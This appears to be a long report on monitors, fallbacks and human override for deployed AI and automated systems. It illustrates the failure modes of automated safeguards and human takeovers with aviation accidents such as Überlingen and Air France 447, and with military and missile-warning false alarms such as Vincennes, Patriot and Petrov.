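A monitor that can take control can also cause an accident. In October 2008 Qantas flight 72, an Airbus A330, was cruising normally near Western Australia when one of the three units that supply its flight data began to send false readings, some of which indicated a dangerously high angle of attack. The flight-control computers, which are designed to prevent stalls, twice pushed the nose down. The sudden movements threw people who were not wearing seat belts against the ceiling and injured more than 100 people. The pilots landed safely at a nearby airport.

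The A330's software followed written rules and had no learned component. It compared readings from all three units and had a filter to ignore brief errors, but Australian investigators found that false spikes could get past the filter if they arrived at a particular interval. MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX relied on a single sensor, so a second one might have prevented those crashes. The A330 already had extra sensors, but its designers had not anticipated this pattern of errors.

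Engineers should therefore assess a needless intervention as a separate failure, with its own severity and tolerable rate. They can reduce the danger by limiting how strongly or how long the monitor can intervene, but these limits may also keep it from preventing a real accident. Auto GCAS involves a similar tradeoff. A failed navigation unit could make the system roll an F-16 upside down and pull it into the ground. Auto GCAS therefore checks the parts it depends on and does not act if one has failed, which leaves the pilot without its protection until the part works again.

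### False alarms and lost performance

Needless interventions can outnumber necessary ones even if the monitor is very accurate. Suppose a car's monitor makes ten checks a second and intervenes needlessly once in a million checks, or about every 28 hours. If the AI issues an unsafe command once in 10,000 hours, the car will have about 360 needless interventions for every necessary one. If each needless intervention is hard braking on a motorway, and one in 10,000 causes a crash, they will cause a crash about every 280,000 hours. A monitor that fails independently of the AI and misses one unsafe command in 1,000 would let one through every 10 million hours, so crashes from needless braking would be about 36 times as frequent as missed unsafe commands.

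False alarms can also lead people to disable the protection. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot said a single needless pull-up would probably make pilots switch it off. Developers can record simulated runs without the monitor, then replay them with it switched on to see which accidents it prevents and which safe journeys it interrupts, a method that Salako and Muhammad cite.

The organisation also loses some of the performance it bought the AI for. The delivery vehicle's monitor has to keep a wet-road distance in all weather unless it can tell when the road is dry. If the fallback works only at moderate speeds, F3269's coverage rule limits the AI to those speeds, even if it could safely go faster. This loss may be acceptable, but a business case that counts the AI's full performance will overstate the benefit.

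### The argument for certified control

Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be simple enough to verify, intervene only when necessary, and also prevent collisions in a wide range of conditions. In snow, for example, a laser scanner, which measures distances by reflecting light off objects, also detects snowflakes. A simple monitor that brakes whenever the scanner detects a few points nearby will stop for snow, but one that ignores those points may hit a motorcycle. To distinguish snow from a motorcycle, the monitor needs software that is probably too complex to verify.

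Certified control makes the main controller prove to a monitor that each action is safe, which works because checking evidence of safety is much easier than finding it. The controller selects laser readings that show a clear road and sends them to the monitor with the proposed action. The sensor signs its readings electronically, so the controller can leave some out but cannot invent any. The monitor then checks that every reading comes from beyond the car's stopping distance, that the readings span the whole lane, and that no gap between them is large enough to hide an obstacle above a set size. If the controller mistakes a fallen branch for snow and removes those readings, it leaves a gap, and the monitor rejects the action.

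Jackson and colleagues tried this on a one-tenth-scale model car, using confetti as snow and plastic cables as branches. The monitor let the car continue through the confetti and rejected the action when the controller had filtered out the cables. The monitor took 32 lines of code, compared with 2,162 for the controller and its libraries, and the team proved it correct by hand. The experiment shows that a simple monitor can check a more complex program, but it used a small car at a fixed assumed speed, and the snow filter contained no machine learning.

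Certified control has weaknesses. The monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and the evidence may not rule out a tall, thin pole. The monitor also relies on the sensor, so a scanner that signs false distances could defeat both the controller and the monitor. If a bug prevents the controller from assembling good evidence, the car will stop on a clear road. Certified control also doesn't suit an AI that turns camera images directly into steering commands, because it may have no intermediate reasoning to present as evidence. An organisation that wants this protection therefore has to ask for it before the developer designs the AI.

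### Where monitors fit poorly

ASTM acknowledges that its architecture will not suit every use. A car can stop, but some systems have no simple safe state for the fallback to reach. A tool that directs air traffic across a region, for example, cannot stop aircraft in midair. If the fallback closes one area, the traffic has to move to another, which may be just as crowded. For a weapon that defends a ship against missiles, holding fire may be the most dangerous choice.

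In other cases, nobody can define a bad command precisely enough for a simple program to check. A monitor can stop a drone from leaving a permitted area, as a German cargo-drone project does by ending the flight, and it can enforce a time limit on an attack. But it cannot easily check whether the people in a vehicle are soldiers or civilians, because that is the difficult judgement the AI was meant to make. These simple limits are still useful because they restrict where and when a mistake can do harm, but within them the organisation depends on the AI's judgement.

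Harm can also build up over many decisions that are acceptable one at a time. Suppose a routing tool sends 40 flights through the same gap between two storms. A monitor that checks each route separately may approve all 40, but if the gap closes, controllers have to redirect them all at once. The repeated activations of MCAS built up in a similar way on a single aircraft. Engineers can limit the total, such as the number of flights sent through one area in an hour, but only for kinds of accumulation they have anticipated.

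When no automatic fallback will work, organisations often rely on a person to take over. Like the delivery vehicle's brakes, that person has to act while recovery is still possible, but people usually need much longer than a tenth of a second to react.

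## Designing an override that people can use

An override is a person's power to stop, reverse or replace a system's action in time to matter. It is easy to provide in name, because almost any system can have an off switch. People can use it only if they have enough time:

time left > time to notice + time to diagnose + time to decide + time to act

People using an override also need information that shows something is wrong, the skill to correct it and permission to try. Their time runs out when recovery becomes impossible, which can be well before anyone is hurt. The delivery vehicle's automatic monitor could intervene as late as 43 metres from the parked lorry. At the same speed, a person who needs five seconds to take over travels 100 metres before the brakes come on, so they must start taking over at least 140 metres away.

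### A takeover that was fast enough

Flight recorders sometimes show how long a takeover took. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Boeing 757 cargo plane and a Tupolev Tu-154 carrying 60 passengers were converging at the same altitude near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both had the collision-avoidance system TCAS. The timings below come from the official German investigation, BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

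| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of nearby traffic |
| 43 | An air traffic controller starts telling the Tupolev crew to descend |
| About 35 | TCAS tells the Boeing crew to descend and the Tupolev crew to climb |
| About 33 | The Boeing's captain switches off the autopilot and starts to descend |
| About 21 | The Boeing reaches the rate of descent that TCAS requires |

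The Boeing's captain passed the time test. He needed about 14 seconds to carry out the instruction and had about 21 left, even though his copilot had just gone to the lavatory. But TCAS had already detected the danger, diagnosed it and selected the manoeuvre, and it had warned him 14 seconds before the instruction. Someone who has to work out alone what has gone wrong would probably need much longer.

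He was also only one pilot on one night. An organisation needs to know how often people take over too late, which it can't work out from a typical takeover time. By the formula for test length, it would need about 3,000 consecutive takeovers, all fast enough, to show with 95% confidence that fewer than one in 1,000 comes too late.

The aircraft collided anyway, because the Tupolev was descending too. All 71 people on board the two aircraft died.

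Controllers in Karlsruhe, who ran the neighbouring airspace, saw the conflict in time but could not act on it. They received a computer warning 128 seconds before the collision. According to the BFU, an ordinary instruction to descend would still have kept the aircraft properly apart if the crew had received it within the next 25 seconds. But Zurich controlled both aircraft, and its direct telephone lines were out of service during technical work. The Karlsruhe controllers tried to call eleven times. They could in theory have broadcast a warning on the international emergency frequency, but the rules required them to coordinate first with the responsible controller, whom they could not reach.

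### Bainbridge's argument

In *Ironies of Automation*, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983) explained why people are often badly placed to take over from a machine. She drew mainly on chemical plants and other process industries, with some examples from aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people the tasks that the designers cannot work out how to automate. These include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Automation also removes the everyday work that would have prepared people for both tasks.

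Taking over from an automated system requires practice. An experienced operator changes a process with a few well-judged adjustments, while an inexperienced one tends to overcorrect and make the process swing back and forth. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so someone who has spent years watching a machine may have become inexperienced again. They also have to do more than the ordinary job, because they usually take over when something unusual is wrong.

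Operators also need knowledge they can recall quickly, which depends on how often they use it. And they need an up-to-date picture of what the process is doing. Bainbridge observed that operators of manual plants sometimes came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to build this picture. Someone who takes over in an emergency has to act without that picture.

Watching the machine is no easier. Bainbridge cites experiments from 1950 in which even highly motivated people could keep their visual attention on a display for no more than about half an hour when little happened on it. Making operators write down readings does not solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they mean. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can, and weighs more factors, the person cannot check each decision as it is made and can only judge whether the results look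 acceptable. This is a serious problem for an organisation that buys an AI system because it has better judgement than the staff, and then relies on the staff to catch its errors.

Automation can still make a system safer overall. Suppose it makes a type of emergency 100 times rarer but leaves people five times more likely to mishandle it. Accidents of that type become 20 times rarer. Airlines may have made a good trade of this kind. But an organisation deploying an untested AI system doesn't know how often the system will hand control to staff, or how much worse they will have become at coping by then. Bainbridge also suspected that early automated plants relied on skills their operators had learned in manual work, which later generations would not have. If so, a deployment could look safe for years before the problem appeared.

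### Air France 447: control returned without warning

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 was cruising over the Atlantic at night when ice crystals probably blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, leaving two copilots to fly by hand while the captain was resting. All 228 people on board died. The final report by the BEA, France's accident investigation agency, describes almost exactly the kind of takeover Bainbridge had warned about.

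The aircraft was still easy to save at that moment. The engines worked normally, and the airspeed on the left-hand display was wrong for only 29 seconds. The pilots mainly needed to hold a steady attitude and thrust until the readings returned. Instead, the pilot flying pulled the nose up sharply and moved the stick from side to side almost as far as it would go. His intervention caused the aircraft to climb about 3,000 feet, lose speed and enter a fatal stall.

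The pilots noticed the disconnection immediately and recognised a problem with the airspeed within about ten seconds, but they got no further with the diagnosis. A continuous stall warning began 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected, and in less than a minute the aircraft had left the range of conditions in which it could fly normally. When the captain returned after about a minute and a half, the BEA thought it was doubtless too late to recover. The aircraft hit the sea nearly three minutes later. The crew therefore had little more than a minute to override successfully, although more than four minutes passed between the disconnection and the impact.

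The information the crew received made diagnosis harder. They received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed. An altitude alert sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds and may have kept them from registering the stall warning. The stall warning later became misleading, because it stopped whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots and the computers rejected the angle-of-attack reading. When the pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct response, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice, he appears to have reacted by pulling the nose back up, which silenced it.

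Neither copilot had practised flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude, or handling unreliable airspeed there. This supports Bainbridge's point about practice, but it isn't clear evidence that skills decay, because the pilots had never been taught these skills. The pilot flying had logged nearly 3,000 hours in the air and his colleague more than 6,500, so flying hours are a poor measure of readiness to take over if the autopilot does most of the flying.

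The crash also exposes a weakness in the time test. The test adds up separate times for noticing, diagnosing, deciding and acting, as if slowness in one step didn't affect the others. In this crash, the pilots' struggle to control the aircraft used up the attention they needed for diagnosis, and their failure to diagnose the problem made control harder. The BEA describes this as a failure of the whole safety model, which assumed that a crew would first steady the aircraft and then find the right procedure. Manufacturers had rated the loss of airspeed readings as a major failure partly because they expected this response, but, as with MCAS, real crews did not reliably respond as expected.

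Earlier incidents could have revealed this. The BEA found that other crews who lost their airspeed at cruising altitude had not carried out the emergency manoeuvre either, and nearly all those who heard a stall warning had considered it irrelevant. Because those aircraft stayed close to their intended paths, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities took having a procedure as evidence that the risk was under control. An organisation should therefore check what people did after every handover, even when it ended well.

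Those incidents also support the argument in *The ironies of human factors* (2025), a later reply to Bainbridge, that people's variability is an asset every other safeguard depends on, not only a liability to be engineered away. The earlier crews did not follow the written response, but they kept flying safely. Accident reports contain little about successes like these, so a designer who reads only accident reports will underestimate what people contribute.

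### Asiana 214: the wrong idea of what the machine was doing

On 6 July 2013, Asiana Airlines flight 214 was approaching San Francisco in clear weather. The Boeing 777 had no technical failure, but it was too high. According to the NTSB's *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the pilot flying selected an autopilot mode he expected to bring the aircraft down faster. The autopilot began a climb instead, because the aircraft was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot then disconnected it and pulled the thrust levers back to idle. This put the automatic throttle into HOLD mode, in which it no longer controls airspeed.

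None of the three pilots in the cockpit noticed the change, but they still had several chances to recover. At 500 feet the engines were idling and the aircraft was descending at about 1,200 feet per minute, when it should have been descending at about 700. Asiana's procedures required a stable approach by that point, so the crew should have climbed away and tried again. At about 200 feet they realized they were low and slow, but they didn't try to climb until they were below 100 feet, which was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall short of the runway, and three passengers died.

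At the descent rate recorded at 500 feet, the crew would have had about 25 seconds before reaching the ground from that height, ten seconds from 200 feet, and five from 100 feet. These times are rough because the actual rate varied, but they show that the crew did not notice the problem for most of the available time. The crew had permission to abandon the landing, and the procedure required it.

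The crash is partly a case of automation bias, which can make people follow a machine's bad advice or overlook a problem because they trust the machine to handle it. The NTSB attributes the poor monitoring to reliance on automation, expectation, workload and fatigue, so it is unclear how much reliance on automation contributed. The NTSB's *Descent Below Visual Glidepath and Impact With Seawall, Asiana Airlines Flight 214* (2014) also found that the pilot flying misunderstood how the autopilot and automatic throttle worked together, and that both Boeing's documents and Asiana's training explained them inadequately. Closer attention might not have helped him if he had misread what he saw.

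Christopher Hart, the agency's acting chairman, said after the investigation that the crew had relied too heavily on systems they did not fully understand. In the same statement, reported in Military & Aerospace Electronics' *NTSB* (2014), he said that automation had made aviation safer. Both can be true because automation can reduce accidents overall by making emergencies rarer, even if crews handle the remaining ones less well.

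### Überlingen: when the person should have deferred

At Überlingen, the danger came from a human instruction that contradicted a machine's correct one. The controller in Zurich noticed the conflict late and told the Tupolev crew to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS issued a command to climb. The pilots had already started to descend, and they continued. A copilot sitting behind them, with no official duties on the flight, pointed out the TCAS command. The pilot in command answered that the controller was guiding them down. The copilot objected again eight seconds before the collision.

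The crew's mistake was reasonable given what they knew. The controller, who was responsible for separating traffic, gave them an explicit instruction and repeated it. But TCAS had information that neither he nor they had. The two aircraft's systems coordinate with each other, so an instruction to climb in one cockpit means that the other crew has probably been told to descend. The controller did not know that TCAS had intervened, because he did not hear the Boeing's crew report their descent by radio and no automatic link passed TCAS instructions to the ground.

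The controller's safeguards had also failed. A colleague had gone to rest, a practice management had tolerated for years, so he was covering two workstations and two radio frequencies while trying to arrange another aircraft's landing with a faulty telephone. The visual conflict alert on his screen was switched off for the technical work, and nobody had told him. An audible alert sounded 32 seconds before the collision, but nobody in the control room noticed it. The Tupolev was meant to be protected by both a controller and its collision-avoidance system, TCAS, but the controller's late instruction led the crew to disregard TCAS. The BFU believes they would have obeyed it if he had said nothing.

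An override lets a person correct the machine's errors but also replace a correct action with a wrong one, and a fair assessment has to count both. Giving a person the final decision is therefore safe only if that person has the relevant information.

### What a reviewer's rejections look like

The same trade-off arises when a person reviews an AI tool's recommendations one by one. Suppose one recommendation in 10,000 is dangerous, and the reviewer rejects 90% of the dangerous ones and 1% of the sound ones. Out of a million recommendations, the reviewer rejects 90 of the 100 dangerous ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 sound ones, so only about one rejection in 112 is justified.

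This reviewer is doing well, since dangerous errors have become ten times rarer, but the work will not feel that way. At 50 recommendations an hour, a dangerous one appears about every 200 hours, while the reviewer wrongly rejects a sound one about every two hours. That is about 100 needless rejections for each dangerous recommendation, and each rejection may delay a flight or annoy a colleague. The reviewer learns from experience that doubts about the tool are nearly always mistaken.

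Someone who learns that lesson will probably begin to reject less. Compare the first reviewer with a more trusting one, who catches only half the dangerous recommendations and wrongly rejects one sound one in 1,000:

| Per million recommendations | Sceptical reviewer | Trusting reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous ones caught | 90 | 50 |
| Dangerous ones missed | 10 | 50 |
| Sound ones rejected | 9,999 | About 1,000 |
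| Share of rejections that are justified | 0.9% | 4.8% |

A manager who judged the two reviewers by how often their rejections were correct would prefer the trusting one, even though that reviewer lets through five times as many dangerous recommendations.

The sceptical reviewer's value depends on what happens after a wrong rejection. If the flight takes its usual route, 111 needless rejections for each danger caught may be acceptable. But rejecting sound advice can itself cause an accident, as at Überlingen. If more than about one wrong rejection in 111 causes as much harm as a dangerous recommendation would, the reviewer makes the system less safe.

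The assumption that the reviewer keeps catching 90% is also doubtful. The example includes nothing to keep attention from fading during the 200 hours between dangers, and Bainbridge describes research in which people used automated help in ways its designers had not intended. In one study, overall performance was worse with computer aid because operators still made the decisions themselves and had the added work of checking the computer. In another, people left most of the work to the computer when they were not busy, but overrode it much more often when they were busy and had the least time to judge it. Bainbridge gives no sample sizes, and the studies used much older systems, so we cannot infer a catch rate for a modern AI tool from them, but they are a good reason to measure that rate under both light and heavy workloads.

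A filter could make the reviewer's task more manageable. Suppose an independent program flags 95% of dangerous recommendations and 1% of sound ones, and the reviewer sees only the flagged ones. If the reviewer is as accurate as before, they catch about 86 of the 100 dangerous recommendations, compared with 90 when they checked everything, but they now check about 10,000 recommendations instead of a million, and nearly half of their rejections are justified. This calculation is optimistic, because the sound recommendations that a filter flags are probably harder to tell from dangerous ones. It still supports Bainbridge's view that an automatic alarm should search for rare events and people should judge what it finds.

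### Making the system's state visible

People can override a system only if they know what it is doing. In all three accidents, someone misunderstood what the system was doing. The Air France crew received no message that the airspeed readings disagreed, the Asiana crew missed a mode change, and the Zurich controller did not know that his visual alert was off. Bainbridge recommends that automatic systems fail obviously. A system that quietly compensates for a growing fault can hide it until it is beyond control.

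An AI tool's display should at least show which functions are working, whether conditions are outside those the organisation approved it for, and what the tool will do next if nobody intervenes. More alarms are not always better, as the noise in the Air France cockpit showed. Showing the mode somewhere on a screen is not enough either, since three pilots on the Asiana flight overlooked the mode change. After that crash, the NTSB called for a warning suited to landing that would account for the aircraft's speed, its height and how long the engines need to respond. Such a warning is more useful than a mode label because it reflects the time left to act.

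A simpler design may help more than a better display. The Asiana pilots had switched off their flight directors (cockpit guidance displays) one at a time. If both had been off at once, the automatic throttle would have returned to controlling airspeed and held the correct 137 knots. According to the NTSB, Boeing's 777 manuals did not mention this. Few crews could deliberately use a safeguard that depends on an undocumented detail of switch positions.

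These recommendations rest mainly on investigators' reconstructions of what went wrong. Such reconstructions are good evidence that poor displays contribute to accidents, but weaker evidence that a particular new display would prevent them. A developer should test a new display on ordinary staff, with realistic distractions, and measure how long the staff take to notice a fault.

### Practice without the automation

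Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise in a simulator if that is impractical. A crude simulator can teach how a process behaves, but fast and accurate reactions require a realistic one. The accident investigators reached similar conclusions. The NTSB noted that Asiana's policy emphasised full use of automation and did not encourage manual flying on ordinary flights. It thought that with more manual flying in training, the pilot would most likely have noticed the falling speed and added power. The BEA asked European regulators to require regular exercises in recovering from a stall by hand, including at high altitude.

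The practice has to resemble the real failure. Both Air France copilots had rehearsed unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous few months. That exercise produced none of the fault messages that filled their screen during the accident, which may be why they did not connect the failure with their training. Nobody can rehearse every fault, and instructors cannot simulate one that no one has thought of. Bainbridge therefore recommends teaching general strategies for stabilising and diagnosing a system, using faults known to the trainer but not to the trainee.

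Controllers who use a routing tool could regularly practise planning traffic without it, first in a simulator and then on quiet days. The organisation would give up the tool's benefits for those hours, and live practice carries some risk. As the tool becomes more reliable, staff get less practice from its failures and need more from training. Bainbridge writes that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training people. A business case that includes savings on training after automation is therefore probably wrong.

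### Seeding errors to measure the reviewer

An organisation can plant dangerous recommendations to measure how many its reviewers catch. In the worked example, waiting for 100 to occur naturally would take 20,000 hours. If a reviewer catches 90 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between about 82% and 95%. A test of this size is precise enough to identify a reviewer who misses half the errors, but far too imprecise to support a claim that a reviewer catches 99.9% of them.

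Planting errors might also keep reviewers alert, but Bainbridge warns against artificially raising a computer's failure rate, because operators will stop trusting it. An organisation can reduce this problem by telling staff that it plants errors, pointing out each one as soon as the reviewer responds, and leaving planted errors out of the tool's published record. It also needs a reliable way to keep any planted error that the reviewer accepts from being acted on. If it cannot guarantee that, it should run the exercise in a simulator.

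The measured catch rate may still be higher than the rate in real operation. People who expect a planted error every hour will probably look harder than people who expect a real one every 200 hours. Testers should therefore plant errors at several frequencies and see whether the catch rate falls as errors become rarer. If it does, the safety calculation should use a lower rate than any measured.

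### A rule for disagreement

When a person and a machine give conflicting instructions with seconds to spare, everyone involved must already know which to follow. The Tupolev crew had contradictory rules. Their operations manual gave air traffic control the highest priority in avoiding collisions, but also prohibited manoeuvres opposite to a TCAS instruction. International guidance also warned against such manoeuvres but left pilots free to use their best judgement. Three months after the crash, the BFU recommended that pilots be required to follow TCAS whatever the controller says, unless doing so is too dangerous. In a passage quoted by FlightGlobal, the agency said the system's philosophy allows pilots only to follow such an instruction. The German broadcaster DW reported that European officials thought the existing rules already required pilots to obey the onboard system, while Russian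 officials expected pilots to weigh both instructions and decide.

The rule that crews follow TCAS is sound because the system coordinates both aircraft. If one crew obeys it and the other uses its own judgement, both aircraft may move in the same direction, even if each crew's decision was sensible. Designers had also studied TCAS for years before it became compulsory. An untested AI system has no such record, and an organisation should not require operators to obey it merely because it is faster.

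For an AI tool that only advises, a better starting rule is to return to the procedure that staff used before the tool was introduced. The reviewer then doesn't have to prove that the tool is wrong or invent an alternative on the spot. This works only while the old procedure is still safe and staff still remember it. Where there is no such procedure, as when an air-defence crew has seconds to decide whether to fire, the organisation has to decide in advance which source staff should follow in which circumstances. Whatever the rule, everyone affected must be able to see that an override has happened. If only the pilots knew the rule, the controller would issue instructions that made matters worse.

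### Protecting people who refuse advice

In the worked example, 99% of a good reviewer's rejections are mistakes. An organisation that disciplines staff for needless rejections, or counts the resulting delays against them, will end up with trusting reviewers. It therefore has to protect staff who refuse in good faith, and judge reviewers mainly by how they handle planted errors. Staff also need a way to be heard. The copilot at Überlingen was right both times he objected, but he had no formal role and his colleagues did not act on what he said.

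The evidence for this remedy is weaker than for the others. It follows from the arithmetic and what is known about incentives, but none of the three accidents is a direct test of it. About eight months before the collision, the company that ran Zurich's air traffic control published a safety policy that encouraged staff to disclose mistakes and proposed a confidential, non-punitive reporting scheme. The BFU found that the company was still putting the new safety culture into practice when the aircraft collided, which suggests that a written promise of protection takes time to change how people work.

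The organisation should protect people who refuse the tool's output, but it should still record their refusals. People also override machines for reasons unrelated to safety, such as boredom or a wish to keep their skills and status. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched it to manual. If reviewers record a brief reason for each refusal, without fear of punishment, the organisation can distinguish a preference for manual work from a recurring fault in the tool. It should let them do this afterwards so that the form doesn't delay the override.

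## What air defence and nuclear warning show about human control

In the first four cases below, a computer system reported an approaching aircraft or missile, and air-defence crews or missile-warning officers had a few minutes or less to decide whether to believe it and act. None of these systems used machine learning, so the cases are evidence about how people use a machine's reports, but not about how often an AI system would be wrong. The last case, from the 2026 Iran war, concerns AI that helped choose targets on the ground.

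### USS Vincennes: correct data, misread

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats when Iran Air flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport, and climbed towards the ship. The ship's Aegis combat system tracked aircraft by radar and displayed them in the control room. The crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter descending to attack. About seven minutes after take-off, the captain, Will Rogers, ordered the crew to fire two missiles, which killed all 290 people on the airliner.

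Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the official inquiry, which had the ship's recorded data to work from. The Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* compares his findings with the Pentagon's first public account:

| | First account | Fogarty's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | More than 500 mph | 400 to 475 mph |
| Altitude | 7,000 to 9,000 feet, diving | 10,000 feet, climbing |
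| Route | Outside the usual air corridor | Inside the corridor |

The crew also remembered a military transponder signal, known as Mode II. According to Snopes, every console showed Mode III, which both military and civilian aircraft use. According to the inquiry's report, *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (Fogarty, 1988), a likely explanation is that an operator had left the equipment that queries transponders set to the area of the airport, where it could pick up a military aircraft on the ground.

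Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied on the system's data alone. But Rogers had only about three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and he was also directing a gun battle. He relied on what his crew told him. Once someone had reported a fighter, others interpreted later readings to fit that report.

The leaked findings blamed the crew rather than the equipment, according to Time's *Blaming Men, Not Machines*, but the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Someone had to compare successive altitude readings on a smaller display. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reported that the defence secretary, Frank Carlucci, promised to modify the displays. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flaws in how the military buys and develops software also contributed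 to the accident. Both explanations can be right, since a system can record an altitude correctly and still display it in a way that a frightened crew will misread.

The crew tried to check by radioing the aircraft four times on a military emergency frequency and three times on a civilian one. They took the lack of an answer as a sign of hostility. Snopes points out that they never tried the air traffic control frequencies, where an airliner would have been most likely to respond. Either an airliner or a fighter could have stayed silent on the frequencies the crew used, so the silence was weak evidence. The commander of a nearby US frigate, the Sides, had judged that the aircraft was no threat, but Rogers did not learn of this in time to stop the launch.

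### Patriot: a wrong label, trusted

In 2003, American crews made nearly the opposite mistake with Patriot, a US Army system that shoots down aircraft and missiles and classifies radar tracks automatically. In March, during the invasion of Iraq, one battery's computer labelled a British Tornado returning to base as a missile homing in on the battery's radar. The electronic query that should have identified the Tornado as friendly got no reply. The crew had about a minute to decide. They believed the label and fired, killing both airmen.

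In early April, Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Scharre's *Army of None* (2018) describes how the crew had left automatic firing switched on while keeping the launchers on standby. When an officer ordered them to make the launchers ready, the system fired by itself and killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. The standby setting had given the crew a kind of override by holding the missiles back, but they removed it with an order meant only as preparation. Fox News' *Patriot Missile Problems Caused Friendly Fire Deaths* describes a third incident, in which a Patriot mistakenly tracked another US fighter, which attacked the radar.

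The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, considered Patriot a substantial success against Iraqi missiles but found three problems. The equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, batteries could not combine their data with other battlefield sensors, and crews ran the system largely automatically because their training had taught them to trust its software. Exercises had already exposed the identification problem. The board called it "not exactly a surprise" and could not understand why nobody had properly fixed it (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, *Patriot Performance in Iraq*).

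Largely automatic operation makes sense under heavy missile attack, when people cannot keep up. In Iraq, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while allied aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Suppose its software wrongly labelled one sortie in 5,000 as a missile. It would report about eight false missiles alongside the nine real ones, so nearly half of its missile reports would be wrong. With 900 real missiles and the same number of sorties, fewer than 1% would be wrong. These figures illustrate the problem rather than estimate Patriot's accuracy, because no battery saw every sortie. Crews could have learned to trust the software in exercises full of simulated missiles and then been badly misled by it in Iraq.

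The board wanted operators to have more involvement and control. According to SpaceNews, it concluded that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that troops should have played a greater part in choosing targets. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) suggests that more operator control would not be enough. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist with more than 35 years' experience of air-defence systems, argues that crews spent their training on routine drills and did not gain the expertise to recognise when Patriot was wrong. They had come to trust the system without good evidence that it was reliable in those conditions. Even if every shot had required the crew's approval, a crew with the same training, shown the same label and given the same minute to decide, might well have approved the one that hit the Tornado.

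Telling all crews to trust their machines less would not have helped either, because the Vincennes crew would have done better to trust Aegis more.

### The false missile warnings of 1979 and 1980

The American missile-warning system had three layers. Satellites and radars scanned for missiles, computers at the North American air defence command (NORAD) processed the data, and command posts at the Pentagon and the bomber force received the results. The two best-known false alarms started in the middle layer.

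On 9 November 1979, NORAD's computers reported a Soviet missile attack because someone had loaded test data into the live system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch*, officials took three minutes to recognise and correct the error. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* connects this alarm with a call that woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser. He was about to ring the president when he learned that the warning was false.

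On 3 June 1980, screens at US command posts showed two incoming missiles, then none, then 200. The Black Vault's *False Nuclear Attack Warning, June 3, 1980* says that bomber crews began manning their aircraft and that several missile crews are believed to have received launch warnings. A 46-cent computer chip had failed. NORAD tested its communication lines by constantly sending messages formatted as attack warnings, with zeros for the number of missiles. The faulty chip replaced some of the zeros with twos.

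In both cases, officers could bypass the faulty computers and check with the satellite and radar operators, who had detected nothing. The numbers on the screens in 1980 were also suspicious because they showed an attack disappearing and then returning a hundred times larger, which a real attack would not do. A chip failure that produced more plausible numbers might have caused more trouble.

Better engineering would have prevented both alarms. *NORAD's Missile Warning System*, a report by Congress's auditors at GAO, blamed poor management for delays in a computer upgrade that had begun in 1968 and was not due to start working until November 1981. It also found that the Air Force had tried to adapt inadequate computers to the task. GAO told Congress in 1985 that the chip and lax test procedures had caused the earlier problems, and that fixing them had cost more than $16 million.

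People disagree about how dangerous these alarms were. In the same testimony, GAO said that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". A commentator in Warrior Maven thinks talk of near misses is greatly exaggerated, because a 1980 Senate study found that nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference, the emergency call that would bring in the president. These views are closer than they sound, since crews had started preparing for war but the procedure still had another stage at which someone could have noticed the mistake.

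### Stanislav Petrov in 1983

Just after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet satellite warning system Oko reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had a few minutes to tell his superiors whether the attack was real. Relations between the two countries were very tense. Three weeks earlier, as Scharre recounts, the Soviet military had shot down an airliner with 269 people on board, and now feared retaliation.

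Petrov reported a malfunction. He expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. He later said he had thought the chances that the alarm was real were about even. The usual explanation for the alarm is that the satellite system misidentified sunlight reflecting off high clouds as rocket exhaust.

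The radars could not detect a missile until it rose above their horizon, so at first they would have shown nothing even in a real attack. Petrov therefore had to decide before the best independent evidence was available, relying on his knowledge of how an attack would probably look and how immature the system was.

### When a person's doubt helped

| Case | Main errors | Time to decide | Independent source |
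|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes | Crew's reading of the data, made worse by the display and by expecting an attack | Under four minutes | Another ship's assessment, which did not reach the captain in time |
| Patriot and the Tornado | Classification software, identification equipment and training | About one minute | None that worked |
| Patriot and the F/A-18 | False track, with automatic firing left on | None once the launchers were ready | None that the crew used |
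| NORAD, 1979 | Test data in the live system | Minutes | Satellites and radars, checked directly |
| NORAD, 1980 | Faulty chip and a badly chosen message format | Minutes | Satellites and radars, checked directly |
| Oko, 1983 | Satellite's detection of launches | Minutes | Ground radars, but only later |

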